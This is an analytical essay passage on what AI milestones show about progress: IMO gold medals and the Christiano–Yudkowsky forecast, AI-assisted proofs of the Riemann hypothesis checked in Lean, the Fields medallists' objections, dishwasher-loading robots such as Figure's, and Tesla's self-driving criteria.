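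Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that hidden tests and a maintainer's written criteria determine the grade. Nobody submits the change to the real project, so the grade is an estimate of whether the maintainer would accept it.

An AI system could therefore beat every contestant at the IOI and still do poorly on FrontierCode. A low score would suggest that maintaining software is harder for AI than contest programming. It would be weaker evidence that AI programs poorly by human standards, because the tasks are hard and a skilled engineer unfamiliar with the projects might also do badly.

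The gap between solving contest problems and working on large software projects might matter less for AI research than for a software company. Researchers often need code that runs a single experiment and won't be maintained, and a computer can automatically measure whether a new training method lowers a model's error. This work is more like solving a contest problem than changing a large project. But researchers also have to choose which experiments to run and interpret unexpected results, and there are no hidden tests for checking those decisions.

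## What does a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad show?

At the IMO, mathematicians read a contestant's whole argument. A right answer that rests on false steps would earn full credit on MATH but little at the IMO. AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal score in July 2025, more than five months before the 2022 bet's first deadline. Sixteen months later, a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859. Forecasters had argued for years about whether the medal would foreshadow a result like that.

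### Six problems over two days

Each country sends up to six students who have not yet started university, and all contestants get the same six problems in algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. They work on three problems a day for two days, with four and a half hours each day and no calculators. A complete solution is worth 7 points, so the maximum score is 42.

The first IMO problem, from 1959, is to prove that the fraction (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) cannot be simplified for any whole number n. A computer could check the first billion values of n, but that would not prove the claim for every n. The proof takes one line. Any number that divides both the top and the bottom also divides 3(14n + 3) − 2(21n + 4), which equals 1, so the two have no common factor except 1. The problems have become much harder since, but a former member of the South Korean team noted in a comment on *I bet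 $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* that the intended solutions still fit on a page.

About half of the contestants win a medal and roughly 8% win gold (Luong and Lockhart, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, 2025). The jury sets the cutoffs after marking, aiming for about two silvers and three bronzes for every gold, so the score needed for gold depends on how the students did that year. Four solved problems are sometimes enough, but in 2025 the cutoff was 35 points, equivalent to five complete solutions, and 67 of the 630 contestants reached it (Axios, *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete*, 2025).

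Researchers in automated proof set up the IMO Grand Challenge to make the gold medal a formal target for AI. The system had to receive the problems in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and answer with Lean proofs within the students' time limit. Its developers also had to release it as open source before the contest, to prevent anyone from adjusting it to the problems and to let others rerun it. Barnett and Besiroglu dropped this last condition from their version of the milestone.

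### Eight per cent against sixteen

The best-known prediction about the medal came out of a November 2021 debate between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. Christiano expected AI to progress fairly smoothly, with large economic effects well before it became overwhelmingly powerful. Yudkowsky expected abrupt changes that forecasters would not predict. They struggled to find near-term questions on which they clearly disagreed, and settled on the IMO.

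| Event, at any olympiad from 2022 to 2025 | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| An AI built before the contest can win gold under the Grand Challenge's time limits | Below 8% | Above 16% |
| An AI can solve the hardest problem under the same conditions | Below 4% | No figure |

If the chance of gold was the same each year, the estimates of 8% and 16% over four olympiads come to only about 2% and 4% per olympiad. Christiano put the chance of a silver or bronze at about 20%, so one of those would not have surprised him.

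The "hardest problem" was usually problem 6, or in some cases problem 3, such as when problem 6 was geometry. Among people, the ability to solve such problems is closely correlated with winning gold. Christiano thought that machines might win gold without being able to solve them, because some problems that are hard for students are easy for a computer. For example, a program can turn many geometry problems into equations and solve them by long calculation. With four contests to try, there was a fair chance that one would have a mix of problems that suited a machine, and most of his 8% came from that possibility. He was more confident that AI would fail at the most inventive problems.

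A former jury member of a Romanian contest known as a harder version of the IMO thought Christiano had still underestimated this gap. The 2015 olympiad had two geometry problems that a program could solve by long calculation, an easy combinatorics problem, an equation in whole numbers and an equation to solve for an unknown function. A specialised system might have scored 35 points on those five without coming close to solving problem 6. But the hardest slots can also go to problems that suit machines. Problem 3 in 2005, for example, was an inequality that the right software can prove in one line.

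Christiano wrote that an AI winning gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from about 25% to about 40%. That doubles the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, so he was treating the medal as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2. He would also raise his probability of a fast takeoff from about 30% to 50%, because a win would suggest that a burst of engineering effort could outpace gradual increases in model size. He granted that a win would support Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict, but warned that theorem proving had attracted little investment and had hardly any trend to extrapolate, so the result would be weaker evidence about AI progress in crowded, valuable fields.

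The two men staked credibility rather than money. If AI won gold, someone who had trusted them equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano, because he had given the event twice the probability. If it did not, that person should trust Christiano only about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky, because Christiano had given that outcome a probability of 92% and Yudkowsky 84%. One reader thought doubling was far too strong a response to forecasts that neither man had put much effort into, and Christiano agreed that people could reasonably update much less.

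### From silver to full marks

Geometry was the first olympiad subject in which AI systems did well, as Christiano and his readers had expected. By early 2024, a system that combined a language model with symbolic reasoning had solved 27 of 30 olympiad geometry problems, compared with an average of 25.9 for human gold medallists. At that summer's IMO, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems. Their combined score of 28 points was in the silver-medal range, one point below gold.

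The conditions were generous. Experts translated the problems into formal languages such as Lean and translated the proofs back, and the computing took two to three days. AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five students solved, but it far exceeded the time limit, so the result met neither of the criteria set by Christiano and Yudkowsky.

| Olympiad | System | Score | How it worked | Who graded it |
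|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (Google DeepMind) | 28 | Formal language, two to three days | Outside mathematicians |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | 35 | Ordinary language, students' time limit | IMO coordinators |
| 2025 | Unreleased model (OpenAI) | 35 | Ordinary language, students' time limit, no tools | Three former IMO medallists |
| 2026 | dots-note-3.0 (RedNote) | 42 | Submitted by a set deadline after the students' exam | IMO's official process |
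| 2026 | Celia (Huawei) | 42 | Submitted by a set deadline after the students' exam | IMO's official process |

A year later, both Google and OpenAI had models that read the official problem statements and wrote proofs in ordinary language within the time limit. Prediction markets had put a low probability on a gold that year. Each model fully solved the first five problems and failed on problem 6. OpenAI's model offered no solution to problem 6, and Alexander Wei, who announced the result, said the model "knew" it didn't have one. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won the prediction about gold. Christiano had also given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which neither model did.

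Google entered officially, while OpenAI tested its model independently on the same problems and announced its score first. According to Lean's own timeline, Harmonic's Aristotle also reached gold that summer and ByteDance's Seed Prover reached silver, both with proofs written in Lean. Publicly available models were far behind. In an outside test on the 2025 problems, xAI's Grok 4 scored 11.9%. Another team reported that the public Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve five of the six problems if people led it through a series of extra steps.

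The mathematician Terence Tao, who won the Fields Medal in 2006, urged caution about all such comparisons. He imagined a team leader who gave the students several days per problem, rewrote the questions in a more convenient form, let all six work together and handed in only the best answer. Students who might not reliably win bronze under the usual rules could then reliably win gold. The leader could also quietly withdraw the team if the results were poor. Tao declined to comment on any score whose method the company had not disclosed before the contest.

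These are good reasons not to rank the companies against one another, or against the students, based on a difference of a few points, but they matter less for judging what AI can do. Google said its model explores many possible solutions in parallel. That would be cheating for a student, but the model would work the same way on a real problem. Silent withdrawal is a bigger problem for forecasters, because it makes a published success more likely regardless of what the typical system can do.

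In July 2026 the Chinese companies RedNote and Huawei both announced perfect scores. Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that RedNote's model, the lightest of the three in its family, was the first AI model to achieve one. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks, according to Estado de Minas' *IA alcança humanos e gabarita Olimpíada Internacional de Matemática* (2026). The organisers gave the companies the problems only after the students had finished.

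Official grading shows whether the proofs are correct, but not how a company produced them. In 2025 the IMO confirmed Google's answers, but its review did not cover the system or process behind them. Anyone can repeat an outside test of a public model, but the IMO organisers have not marked the proofs. RedNote said it would release dots-note-3.0 openly, which would let outsiders check how well it does without the company's help.

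### How strong was the evidence?

A gold medal is harder to attribute to memorisation than a high score on MATH, because the problems did not exist when the companies trained their models. No model could have memorised the solutions the way Qwen2.5-Math had memorised MATH-500. Some readers of the $500 bet suspected that a system trained on every published olympiad problem would still have an unfair advantage. One guessed that a couple of problems at any new IMO would be similar enough to old ones for such a system to solve without much creativity. But two problems are worth only 14 points, well short of a gold medal, and ambitious students also practise on many old problems.

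Guessing doesn't help either, because a contestant who guesses the answer to an IMO problem still has to prove it.

IMO problems also take people much longer than those in earlier tests. Wei roughly estimates that the best people need about a minute for a MATH problem, 10 minutes for an AIME question and 100 minutes for an IMO problem. OpenAI's o1 passed 90% on MATH in September 2024. Ten months later, models could solve IMO problems, which take people about a hundred times as long.

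The most informative part of the 2025 result was that the winning systems were language models of the kind that companies also use for writing and code. Thang Luong, who led Google's effort, told Axios that its model was very close to the main Gemini model. When the $500 bet was new, one reader expected the programs that succeeded at mathematics to be "generally incompetent at most real world tasks", like AlphaGo Zero, which only plays Go. The reader reasoned that such programs could practise without limit because a proof checker such as Lean can automatically check their work. AlphaProof, in 2024, was a specialised program of this kind.

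This makes a chess-like shortcut less likely but doesn't rule one out. Google trained its model further on theorem proving and gave it a selection of good solutions and some general hints on approaching IMO problems. Contestants get much more coaching than that, but the medal is still somewhat weaker evidence because Google adapted a general model for this contest.

Luck can explain only part of the 2025 scores. Both models scored exactly at the gold cutoff, so one point less would have meant silver. But two companies got the same result separately, and the perfect scores of 2026 would have won gold in any year.

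Critics have a better case when they point to the style of the problems. Somebody has already solved every IMO problem, and the contestant knows that a short solution exists, but a researcher may not know whether a statement is true, and a proof may run to hundreds of pages. One reader answered that "prove or disprove" is only about twice as hard as "prove" for a machine, which can try both at once. That addresses the uncertainty, but not the length of the proofs or the harder task of deciding what is worth proving.

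The contestants are teenagers, but that matters less. One AI researcher estimated that about 20 of the 17 million American pupils in grades 9 to 12 could win gold, and most professional mathematicians could not win one without practice. But this rarity only shows how unusual the skill is among people, which is also the weakness of the argument from expert scores on MMLU. Another reader of the $500 bet thought that contest mathematics would be much easier for a language model than for a person, relative to designing an enjoyable game. If so, judging AI by the medal would overstate its progress on work like game design. The bettor expected a system good at reasoning and search to learn game design too, once it had enough experience and feedback.

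Another objection is that most valuable work can't be checked the way a proof can. This applied fully to AlphaProof, but less to OpenAI's 2025 model, whose proofs ran to several pages and took experts hours to grade. Wei presented that result as progress beyond training on automatically checked answers. A proof written in ordinary language is harder to check than a MATH answer, which a program grades instantly, but easier than a business plan, which may take years to succeed or fail.

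The most careful estimate of the distance from gold to transformative AI comes from a commenter who appears to be Christiano. He described IMO problems as significantly easier than the work of productive scientists but "just not very far away". He estimated that the hardest research problems in mathematics take 100 to 1,000 times as long as an IMO problem, and that research that transforms the economy would fall in between. Contestants have 90 minutes per problem, so the hardest research problems would take 150 to 1,500 hours, or about four working weeks to nine months. Another reader put transformative research at the top of that range.

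The commenter expected the gap to close with 1,000 to 10,000 times more computing power, or equally large improvements in algorithms, plus a serious effort to collect data and feedback for particular research tasks. If the gold had come in 2023, transformative AI would probably have followed well before 2030. Because it came in 2025, the same reasoning suggests a somewhat later date.

### From the olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

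One sceptic commenting on the $500 bet wrote that proving a major theorem unaided requires "quite different capabilities than winning an IMO". Later events have tested that claim thoroughly only in mathematics.

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how regularly the prime numbers thin out. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and the standard estimate, the logarithmic integral, gives about 78,628, an error of 130. If the hypothesis is true, the error for any number x above 2,657 is less than √x × ln x ÷ (8π), which is about 550 for one million. No one has proved a limit nearly this tight for very large numbers without assuming the hypothesis.

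In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had made progress on a related question about the primes. Anthropic explained that Claude had been asked to settle the hypothesis itself, which it could not do, and that the progress was an unintended by-product. Scientific American wrote in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

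On 8 September, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The problem is whether a smooth fluid flow described by the Navier–Stokes equations can break down in a finite time. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician involved in the work on the problem: "This is a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment." The comparison also gives forecasters a reason for caution, because Deep Blue's victory turned out to be better evidence about chess than about general intelligence.

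In October, OpenAI released 377 more results, most of them from a single prompt (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he said he had discovered working with Claude (statement quoted in Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Alpöge also tried to produce a version for people to read, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

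Volunteers verified the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four checks. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same result. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement, so no altered definition could have made the theorem trivial. Finally, several independent programs checked every step, leaving none of the gaps that let wrong programs pass APPS. Two of these programs have themselves been formally proved unable to accept a false argument.

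However, a Lean proof guarantees nothing about the written argument that comes with it. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof.

The sceptic was right that the 2025 models could not do this. But in sixteen months AI went from solving five olympiad problems to solving the most famous open problem in mathematics, and the judgement that IMO problems were "just not very far away" from research has held up much better, at least for mathematics. Anyone who took the gold medal in July 2025 as a sign that AI would soon prove important theorems made a good forecast.

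It is less clear how much of the work Claude did alone. Torres cites reporting by Quanta Magazine that Alpöge spent months on it, repeatedly guiding Claude with expert knowledge. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) gives Alpöge's account, in which he started in an easier setting and then steered the work towards one where he might combine two ideas, and Claude supplied a key suggestion near the end. OpenAI's October results are better evidence of independent work, because most needed only one prompt, though the problems were less famous.

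AI may also have approached the hypothesis differently from the way a brilliant student approaches an olympiad problem. A reader of the $500 bet had remarked that research problems in some areas are easier than the harder IMO problems for anyone who knows enough earlier results and can combine them. That is difficult for people because learning the results takes so long. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, quoted in the same Quanta report, said that Alpöge's proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Wide reading makes an expert score on MMLU less impressive in a language model than in a person, but it may have helped make this proof possible.

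Progress may be slower in other sciences. Volunteers used computers to check 17 million lines of reasoning in a day, but no program can confirm that a new drug is safe.

### A proxy for understanding

Three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a declaration against how AI companies use mathematics. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) gives the full text and lists the signatories, including Tao. They accept that AI can now solve major outstanding problems in many fields. But they object that companies treat the problems as a benchmark, when solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding why things are true.

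In the past, they write, solving a famous problem was a sure sign of new insights and methods. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify the argument until a student could learn it from a textbook. Companies that rush out one solution after another leave no time for this, or for crediting earlier work. Young mathematicians also train by struggling with problems for years, and they lose that training if a machine supplies the answers.

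In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Tim Gowers (2026), himself a Fields medallist, gives an example of such training. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by looking at the gaps between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have gaps of 7, 19, 37 and 61. The gaps between those are 12, 18 and 24, which rise by 6 each time. He found that taking differences repeatedly leads to a constant sequence for any power. He learned a lot from this, though he never came near a proof of the theorem.

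The November results show that a proof can now exist well before people understand it. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three of them by how well people have understood them. The first is a readable proof, written with heavy AI assistance, that an idealised frictionless fluid can break down in finite time. A new Navier–Stokes proof by Alpöge and Buckmaster comes second, because its strategy is clear but the paper needs proper rewriting. The Riemann proof comes last because it exists only as code.

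This affects what a forecaster can learn from the proofs. When a person solves a famous problem, others can infer that the person has deep insight and will probably have more good ideas. That inference is less secure for a machine until somebody can read its proof and see whether it contains a new idea or an enormous calculation. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, suggests that mathematicians should give "motivated explanations" the same kind of credit they have given proofs. Testing AI on such explanations would come closer to measuring what the medallists value, but no computer could mark them.

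Some people doubted the declaration would last. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, points out that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully understood. He argues that if celebrated problems turn out not to be especially difficult for machines, that is itself a discovery. In the other reply, M. Levent Doğan finds it strange that universities spent decades rewarding people for producing papers and now blame machines for being good at it.

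Nguyen's point is close to Barnett's conclusion that MATH was easier than people had believed. But Nguyen's point is a much weaker reason to leave timelines unchanged when mathematicians had failed to solve the problem for 167 years. Even if the problem was hard only for people, a machine has now done something that people could not.

The medallists object to what AI is doing to mathematics, and their objection gives no reason to doubt that AI is advancing quickly. Five days after the declaration, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society wrote to its president to warn that AI may endanger humanity. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, explains that mathematicians can see for themselves, perhaps more clearly than other scientists, that AI is developing alarmingly fast. Tao supported that letter too.

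## What would a robot that puts away the dishes show?

The 2022 bet also included two physical milestones: self-driving software from Tesla and a robot that handles dishes. Most adults can drive and wash dishes, but very few could solve an IMO problem. Yet by early December 2026 a mathematician working with Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, while no robot had publicly met the dish condition. When Barnett looked back at the seven predictions, the dish prediction was the only one he still suspected was fundamentally right. He could not work out why he had chosen the self-driving one.

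### What the dish condition rules out

Under Barnett and Besiroglu's terms, the robot must load an ordinary dishwasher, unload it and stack the dishes in a cabinet. Most of their conditions rule out demonstrations that look more impressive than they are.

The dishes must start in natural positions, and the robot may not follow preprogrammed movements. Many factory robots work that way. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, gives the example of an arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. Such an arm could put away plates if someone set each plate on a mark, but it would miss them if the rack moved a few centimetres.

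One reader of the offer thought that Boston Dynamics, a robot maker, had already claimed in 2016 that its robot could do the job slowly. Barnett replied that the video showed a robot putting one cup in a dishwasher and one can in the trash, apparently with pre-programmed movements. The bet requires enough footage or data to time the robot on at least ten dishes. Handling ten dishes is more than ten times as hard as handling one cup, because the dishes lean on one another in the rack and each plate has to go on top of the last.

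Barnett called speed "a major part of the prediction". A slow robot can stop after every movement, look again and correct itself, so the limit of 120% of human time tests whether a robot can react while it moves. A reader who worked with robots found this limit particularly harsh, and would have expected success by 2030 if it were removed and the dishwasher were known in advance.

The limit on errors is stricter still, because it applies to the whole job. Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, counted 61 actions in its dishwasher demonstration. If each action had a 1% chance of going wrong, independently of the others, 46% of runs would contain an error. To keep that share below 1%, the robot could make only about one error in 6,000 actions. This somewhat overstates the difficulty, because the bet counts only errors that could break a dish, and a robot can close a drawer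 badly or miss a cup and try again without that risk.

Proving such a low error rate takes many runs. A robot with a true error rate of 1% would get through 100 runs without an error 37% of the time, and through 299 runs 5% of the time. At four minutes each, 299 runs would take about 20 hours, plus the time spent putting the dishes back. This resetting is one reason testing robots costs more than testing language models, as *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* explains. One of the bet's readers doubted that anyone would bother to film so many tests, but 20 hours of testing is a small expense for a company with billions of dollars. The lack of a published error rate is therefore some evidence that the rate is well above 1%.

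The terms don't explicitly require transfer, which is the ability to do a learned task with new objects or in new places without retraining, so a robot could meet the condition in one kitchen and fail in another. One reader suggested ruling out any training in the kitchen used for the test, but the published terms don't mention it. Another pointed out that a robot might work only under certain lighting and with one model of dishwasher, after someone had scanned all the crockery with a laser and glued radio tags to the cutlery.

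### Why an easy chore is hard to automate

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers play checkers or do well on intelligence tests, but extremely hard to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. This is now called Moravec's paradox. He argued that animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so evolution has refined these skills until they feel effortless, while abstract reasoning is recent and still takes noticeable effort. If that is right, how hard a task feels is a poor guide to how hard it is to automate. People relied on that feeling when they overestimated the difficulty of automating chess and underestimated the difficulty of automating the dishes.

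Putting away dishes is hard partly because it involves physical contact. Rivière and Denain note that a robot crossing a room can be 10 cm off course without harm, but a robot reaching for a glass cannot. It also has to grip the glass firmly enough to hold it without breaking it. Simulations are less reliable for practising this than for practising navigation. If the robot walks, lifting something also changes its balance, and taking a step changes what it can reach.

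Kitchens also differ. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), an announcement of a robot model from another Californian company, says that the biggest challenge in robotics is working out how to do even a simple task in a new setting or with new objects, rather than agility or dexterity. A robot that has learned to lift one family's mugs by the handle may encounter a mug without a handle, or the same mug upside down behind a salad bowl.

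The third problem is a shortage of data. MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026) points out that language models learned from text people had already written for other purposes, but there is no comparable record of how hard to press a mop or how best to grip a cup. Companies have to produce that data. The reporter hired a humanoid robot from Tau, a company that sells cheap cleaning in exchange for training data. Operators a few miles away watched through the robot's cameras and controlled it.

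Remote operation also helps to test one reader's view that the dish milestone depended on a robot's hardware at least as much as its software. If a person can clean a flat through a robot's cameras and hands, the hardware is good enough for that job and the robot lacks the software to control it. The same test would show whether today's robot hands could handle ten dishes at close to human speed.

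### From camera images to movements

Most leading companies now use a vision-language-action model, a single large network that takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. The most common way to train one starts with a person operating the robot through the task hundreds of times. The network then learns to predict the person's next movement from the camera images at each moment.

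Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes the system behind its dishwasher demonstration as three parts that run at different speeds. The slowest part interprets the scene and an instruction such as "Carry the bowls to the counter", then passes a goal to the second part as numbers. The second part combines the goal with images from cameras in the head and palms, readings from touch sensors in the fingertips, and the current position of every joint. It sets a target for each joint, from the legs to the individual fingers, 200 times a second. The third part turns these targets into motor commands 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot balanced. Figure trained that part in simulation, using more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement, and it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

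This design can work with surprisingly simple senses. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of robot challenges said he had thought that two of them, turning a key and spreading peanut butter, would require a sense of force. Physical Intelligence's robots managed both within months by vision alone, after training on more demonstrations, and he said he had "wildly underestimated" what was possible. However, the robots were not reliable. Rivière and Denain report that they succeeded only about 52% of the time on average and took about five times as long as a person to use the key.

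### How close have robots come?

Figure published its dishwasher run in January 2026, weeks after the bet's first deadline. A humanoid robot unloaded a dishwasher, carried the dishes across a full-sized kitchen, stacked them in cabinets, then reloaded the machine and started it. The robot did this in four minutes without human help. When its hands were full, it closed a drawer with its hip and lifted the dishwasher door with its foot.

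| Clause | Evidence from Figure's run | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Loads and unloads a dishwasher and stacks the dishes in a cabinet | Did all of this with glasses, bowls and plates, but not with small cutlery | Mostly |
| No pre-programmed movements | The network chose movements from its sensors | Yes, by Figure's account |
| Natural starting positions | One kitchen, with no information on how much the arrangement of dishes varied | Unclear |
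| Under 120% of human time | Roughly 40% slower than a person | No |
| Errors in fewer than 1% of full tests | No error rate and no number of attempts | Not shown |

The speed estimate and the remark about cutlery come from Rivière and Denain. "40% slower" could mean that the robot takes 40% longer than a person, or that it works at 60% of human speed and so takes 67% longer. It fails the condition either way, but narrowly compared with many household robots, which take several times as long as a person. Rivière and Denain also think speed matters little to a household, because the robot can work while everyone is out.

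The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes the missing error rate and the use of plastic dishes. Plastic dishes don't disqualify the demonstration, because the bet counts anything that would probably break a dish in an ordinary kitchen. But someone would have to judge whether each fumble meets that standard, and the video shows only one run.

Other robots have shown some of the abilities Figure's lacked. Sunday, a start-up, has shown its robot handling cutlery and says it can do so in unfamiliar houses. That robot was at least four times slower than a person. The bet allowed a group of models to share the work on MMLU, but the dish condition requires one robot to do everything.

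In September 2026, Figure tested its next model, Helix 2.5, in 30 rented homes around San Francisco where the company had collected no data. The chores were picking up toys in living rooms, making beds and folding towels, and none involved dishes. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that the robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%.

腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* explains that the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass, with no partial credit, and that a single safety intervention by a person counted as failure. A robot with a 96% chance of putting away each toy would clear all 14 toys only 56% of the time. The robot had learned the three chores elsewhere, so the test covered new homes and objects but not new tasks.

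An otherwise identical model scored only 9% without pretraining on Index, Figure's collection of recordings of people doing everyday activities. According to Fox (2026), in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*, more than 90,000 people contribute to Index each week, and performance rose steadily as Figure added data. This suggests that much of the difficulty behind Moravec's paradox may have been a lack of examples, which companies can pay to collect. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*, asks whether Figure can reach 95% within a few months. Even then, the failure rate would be five times the error rate that the dish condition allows, although many failures, such as a missed toy, would not break anything.

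爱范儿 reports that Helix 2.5's success rate in unfamiliar homes equalled that of the older Helix 02 at a single site where Figure had collected data. Helix 02 is the system that loaded the dishwasher. If it failed at comparable chores nearly half the time in a familiar place, it was probably far from 99% with dishes, too.

Sunday has published the best figures for reliability in real homes, but they are for laundry. 周 (2026), in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*, reports on a trial that autumn in 20 homes that the robot had never been in. The robot, Memo, completed 121 folding sessions with 1,860 garments and had no hardware failures. It worked without remote control 99.8% of the time.

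That last figure is a share of time, not a success rate. If each session took an hour, or about four minutes per garment, 0.2% of the total is about 15 minutes. Sunday says that human interventions lasted less than three minutes on average, so there would have been at least five. If they all fell in different sessions, about 4% of sessions needed help. The robot could also have folded some garments badly without anyone stepping in. In July, the company had claimed a success rate above 99% for folding in unfamiliar homes. In IT之家's *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%* (2026), Sunday's chief executive, Tony Zhao, makes a complaint about the industry that Barnett and Besiroglu had anticipated, that outsiders usually can't tell how many attempts a robot needed for a video.

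Many companies had good reason to begin with laundry. The roboticist Ayanna Howard, quoted in 凤凰网科技's *数十亿美元机器人公司，为何都盯上了叠衣服？* (2026), points out that dropping a garment usually does no damage. A person can also bring the clothes to the robot, so the robot doesn't have to move around the house. Dishes have neither advantage. But even folding is still slow. Helix 2.5 took more than five minutes to fold four towels, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). As late as 3 December 2026, DeGeurin (2026), in *Robots are finally folding towels*, described folding a single towel as one of the trickiest tasks for robots.

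Robots reach very low error rates when the objects are uniform or the surroundings fixed. Rivière and Denain describe a robot from DYNA Robotics that folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with 99.4% success and no human help. Robots that pick or unload goods in warehouses succeed more than 99% of the time, and perhaps as much as 99.9%. Figure has shown most of the movements that the dish condition requires, Helix 2.5 and Memo have shown transfer, and DYNA has shown reliability. Nobody has yet shown all three together with breakable objects at nearly human speed.

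Robots do worse on broad tests than in any of these demonstrations. They fail about 88% of household tasks, according to Stanford's latest AI Index, as reported in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026). The figure probably comes from BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of 1,000 simulated household activities. A simulated test can understate a robot's ability if the simulator models physical contact badly. But the benchmark covers far more chores than a company would show in a video, so it is better evidence of general household skill.

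The dish condition therefore remains unmet, more than nine years after Yudkowsky's essay described a panelist who said AI would need at least two years to do almost the same task.

### Tesla and the 100,000 miles

The self-driving condition depends on Tesla's own figures, which must include mistakes that a driver prevented. The car must also be able, at least in theory, to travel between any two legal places in the United States.

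Tesla has published crash rates for cars that use the software under a driver's supervision, but such rates can't show how safely the software would drive alone. Suppose the software would cause a crash every 20,000 miles without supervision, and the driver prevents 99 out of 100 of them. The published figure would be one crash per 2 million miles, which is 20 times better than the bet's threshold, even though the software alone would be five times worse than the threshold.

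Prevented mistakes are hard to count because somebody has to decide what would have happened if the driver hadn't intervened. If a driver brakes because the car seems slow to notice a cyclist, the car might have been about to stop anyway. So the condition is unproven, and the published crash rates don't show whether Tesla's software is good enough.

Driverless taxis partly avoid this problem because nobody is at the wheel to prevent a crash. Rivière and Denain describe self-driving cars as widely deployed and call navigation the most mature ability in robotics. The bet's threshold is one major mistake, such as a collision or gross traffic violation, per 100,000 miles. At that rate, a fleet that drove a million miles a week would make ten major mistakes every week. A company could hardly run a large service for long that way, so the best driverless taxis have probably done better than the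 threshold. They would still not satisfy the bet, because they operate within limited areas, sometimes with people monitoring them remotely, and most of them are not Teslas.

Barnett himself objected that the bar was too low. He remembered aiming for something like human-level performance, but had not worked out what that meant in numbers. He wrote that self-driving technology was already quite good in 2022, and that most people drive well over 100,000 miles in their lives. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year reaches 100,000 miles in a little over eight years.

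One reader wondered whether most people would also make a dangerous mistake over that distance. That seems likely if running a red light counts, even when nobody is hurt. By that standard, the threshold is close to human level, and Barnett's first intention was better than he later thought. Choosing Tesla was the bigger flaw, because it made the milestone depend on one company's technology and its willingness to publish an unflattering statistic.

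### Could AGI arrive before the dishes are done?

Barnett found it baffling that AGI could be imminent while AI still struggled to drive, put away dishes and solve word problems. His critics thought that AI that was extremely good at software engineering could transform the world while robots were still clumsy.

The disagreement was milder than it sounds. One critic expected good results on word problems before AGI, and thought good self-driving cars and dish robots would more likely than not come before it too. But this critic would not have been astonished if AGI came before the cars and robots.

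The lack of a dish robot is stronger evidence against short timelines on Barnett's view than on the critics' view. Suppose, for illustration, that someone put a 20% chance on AGI by 2030 before considering robots. On Barnett's view, dish robots should arrive well before AGI, so the chance of having none by the end of 2026 might be 30% if AGI arrives by 2030 and 80% if it doesn't. Their absence would then lower the 20% to 9%. On the critics' view, the chances might be 75% and 80%, and the 20% would fall only to 19%.

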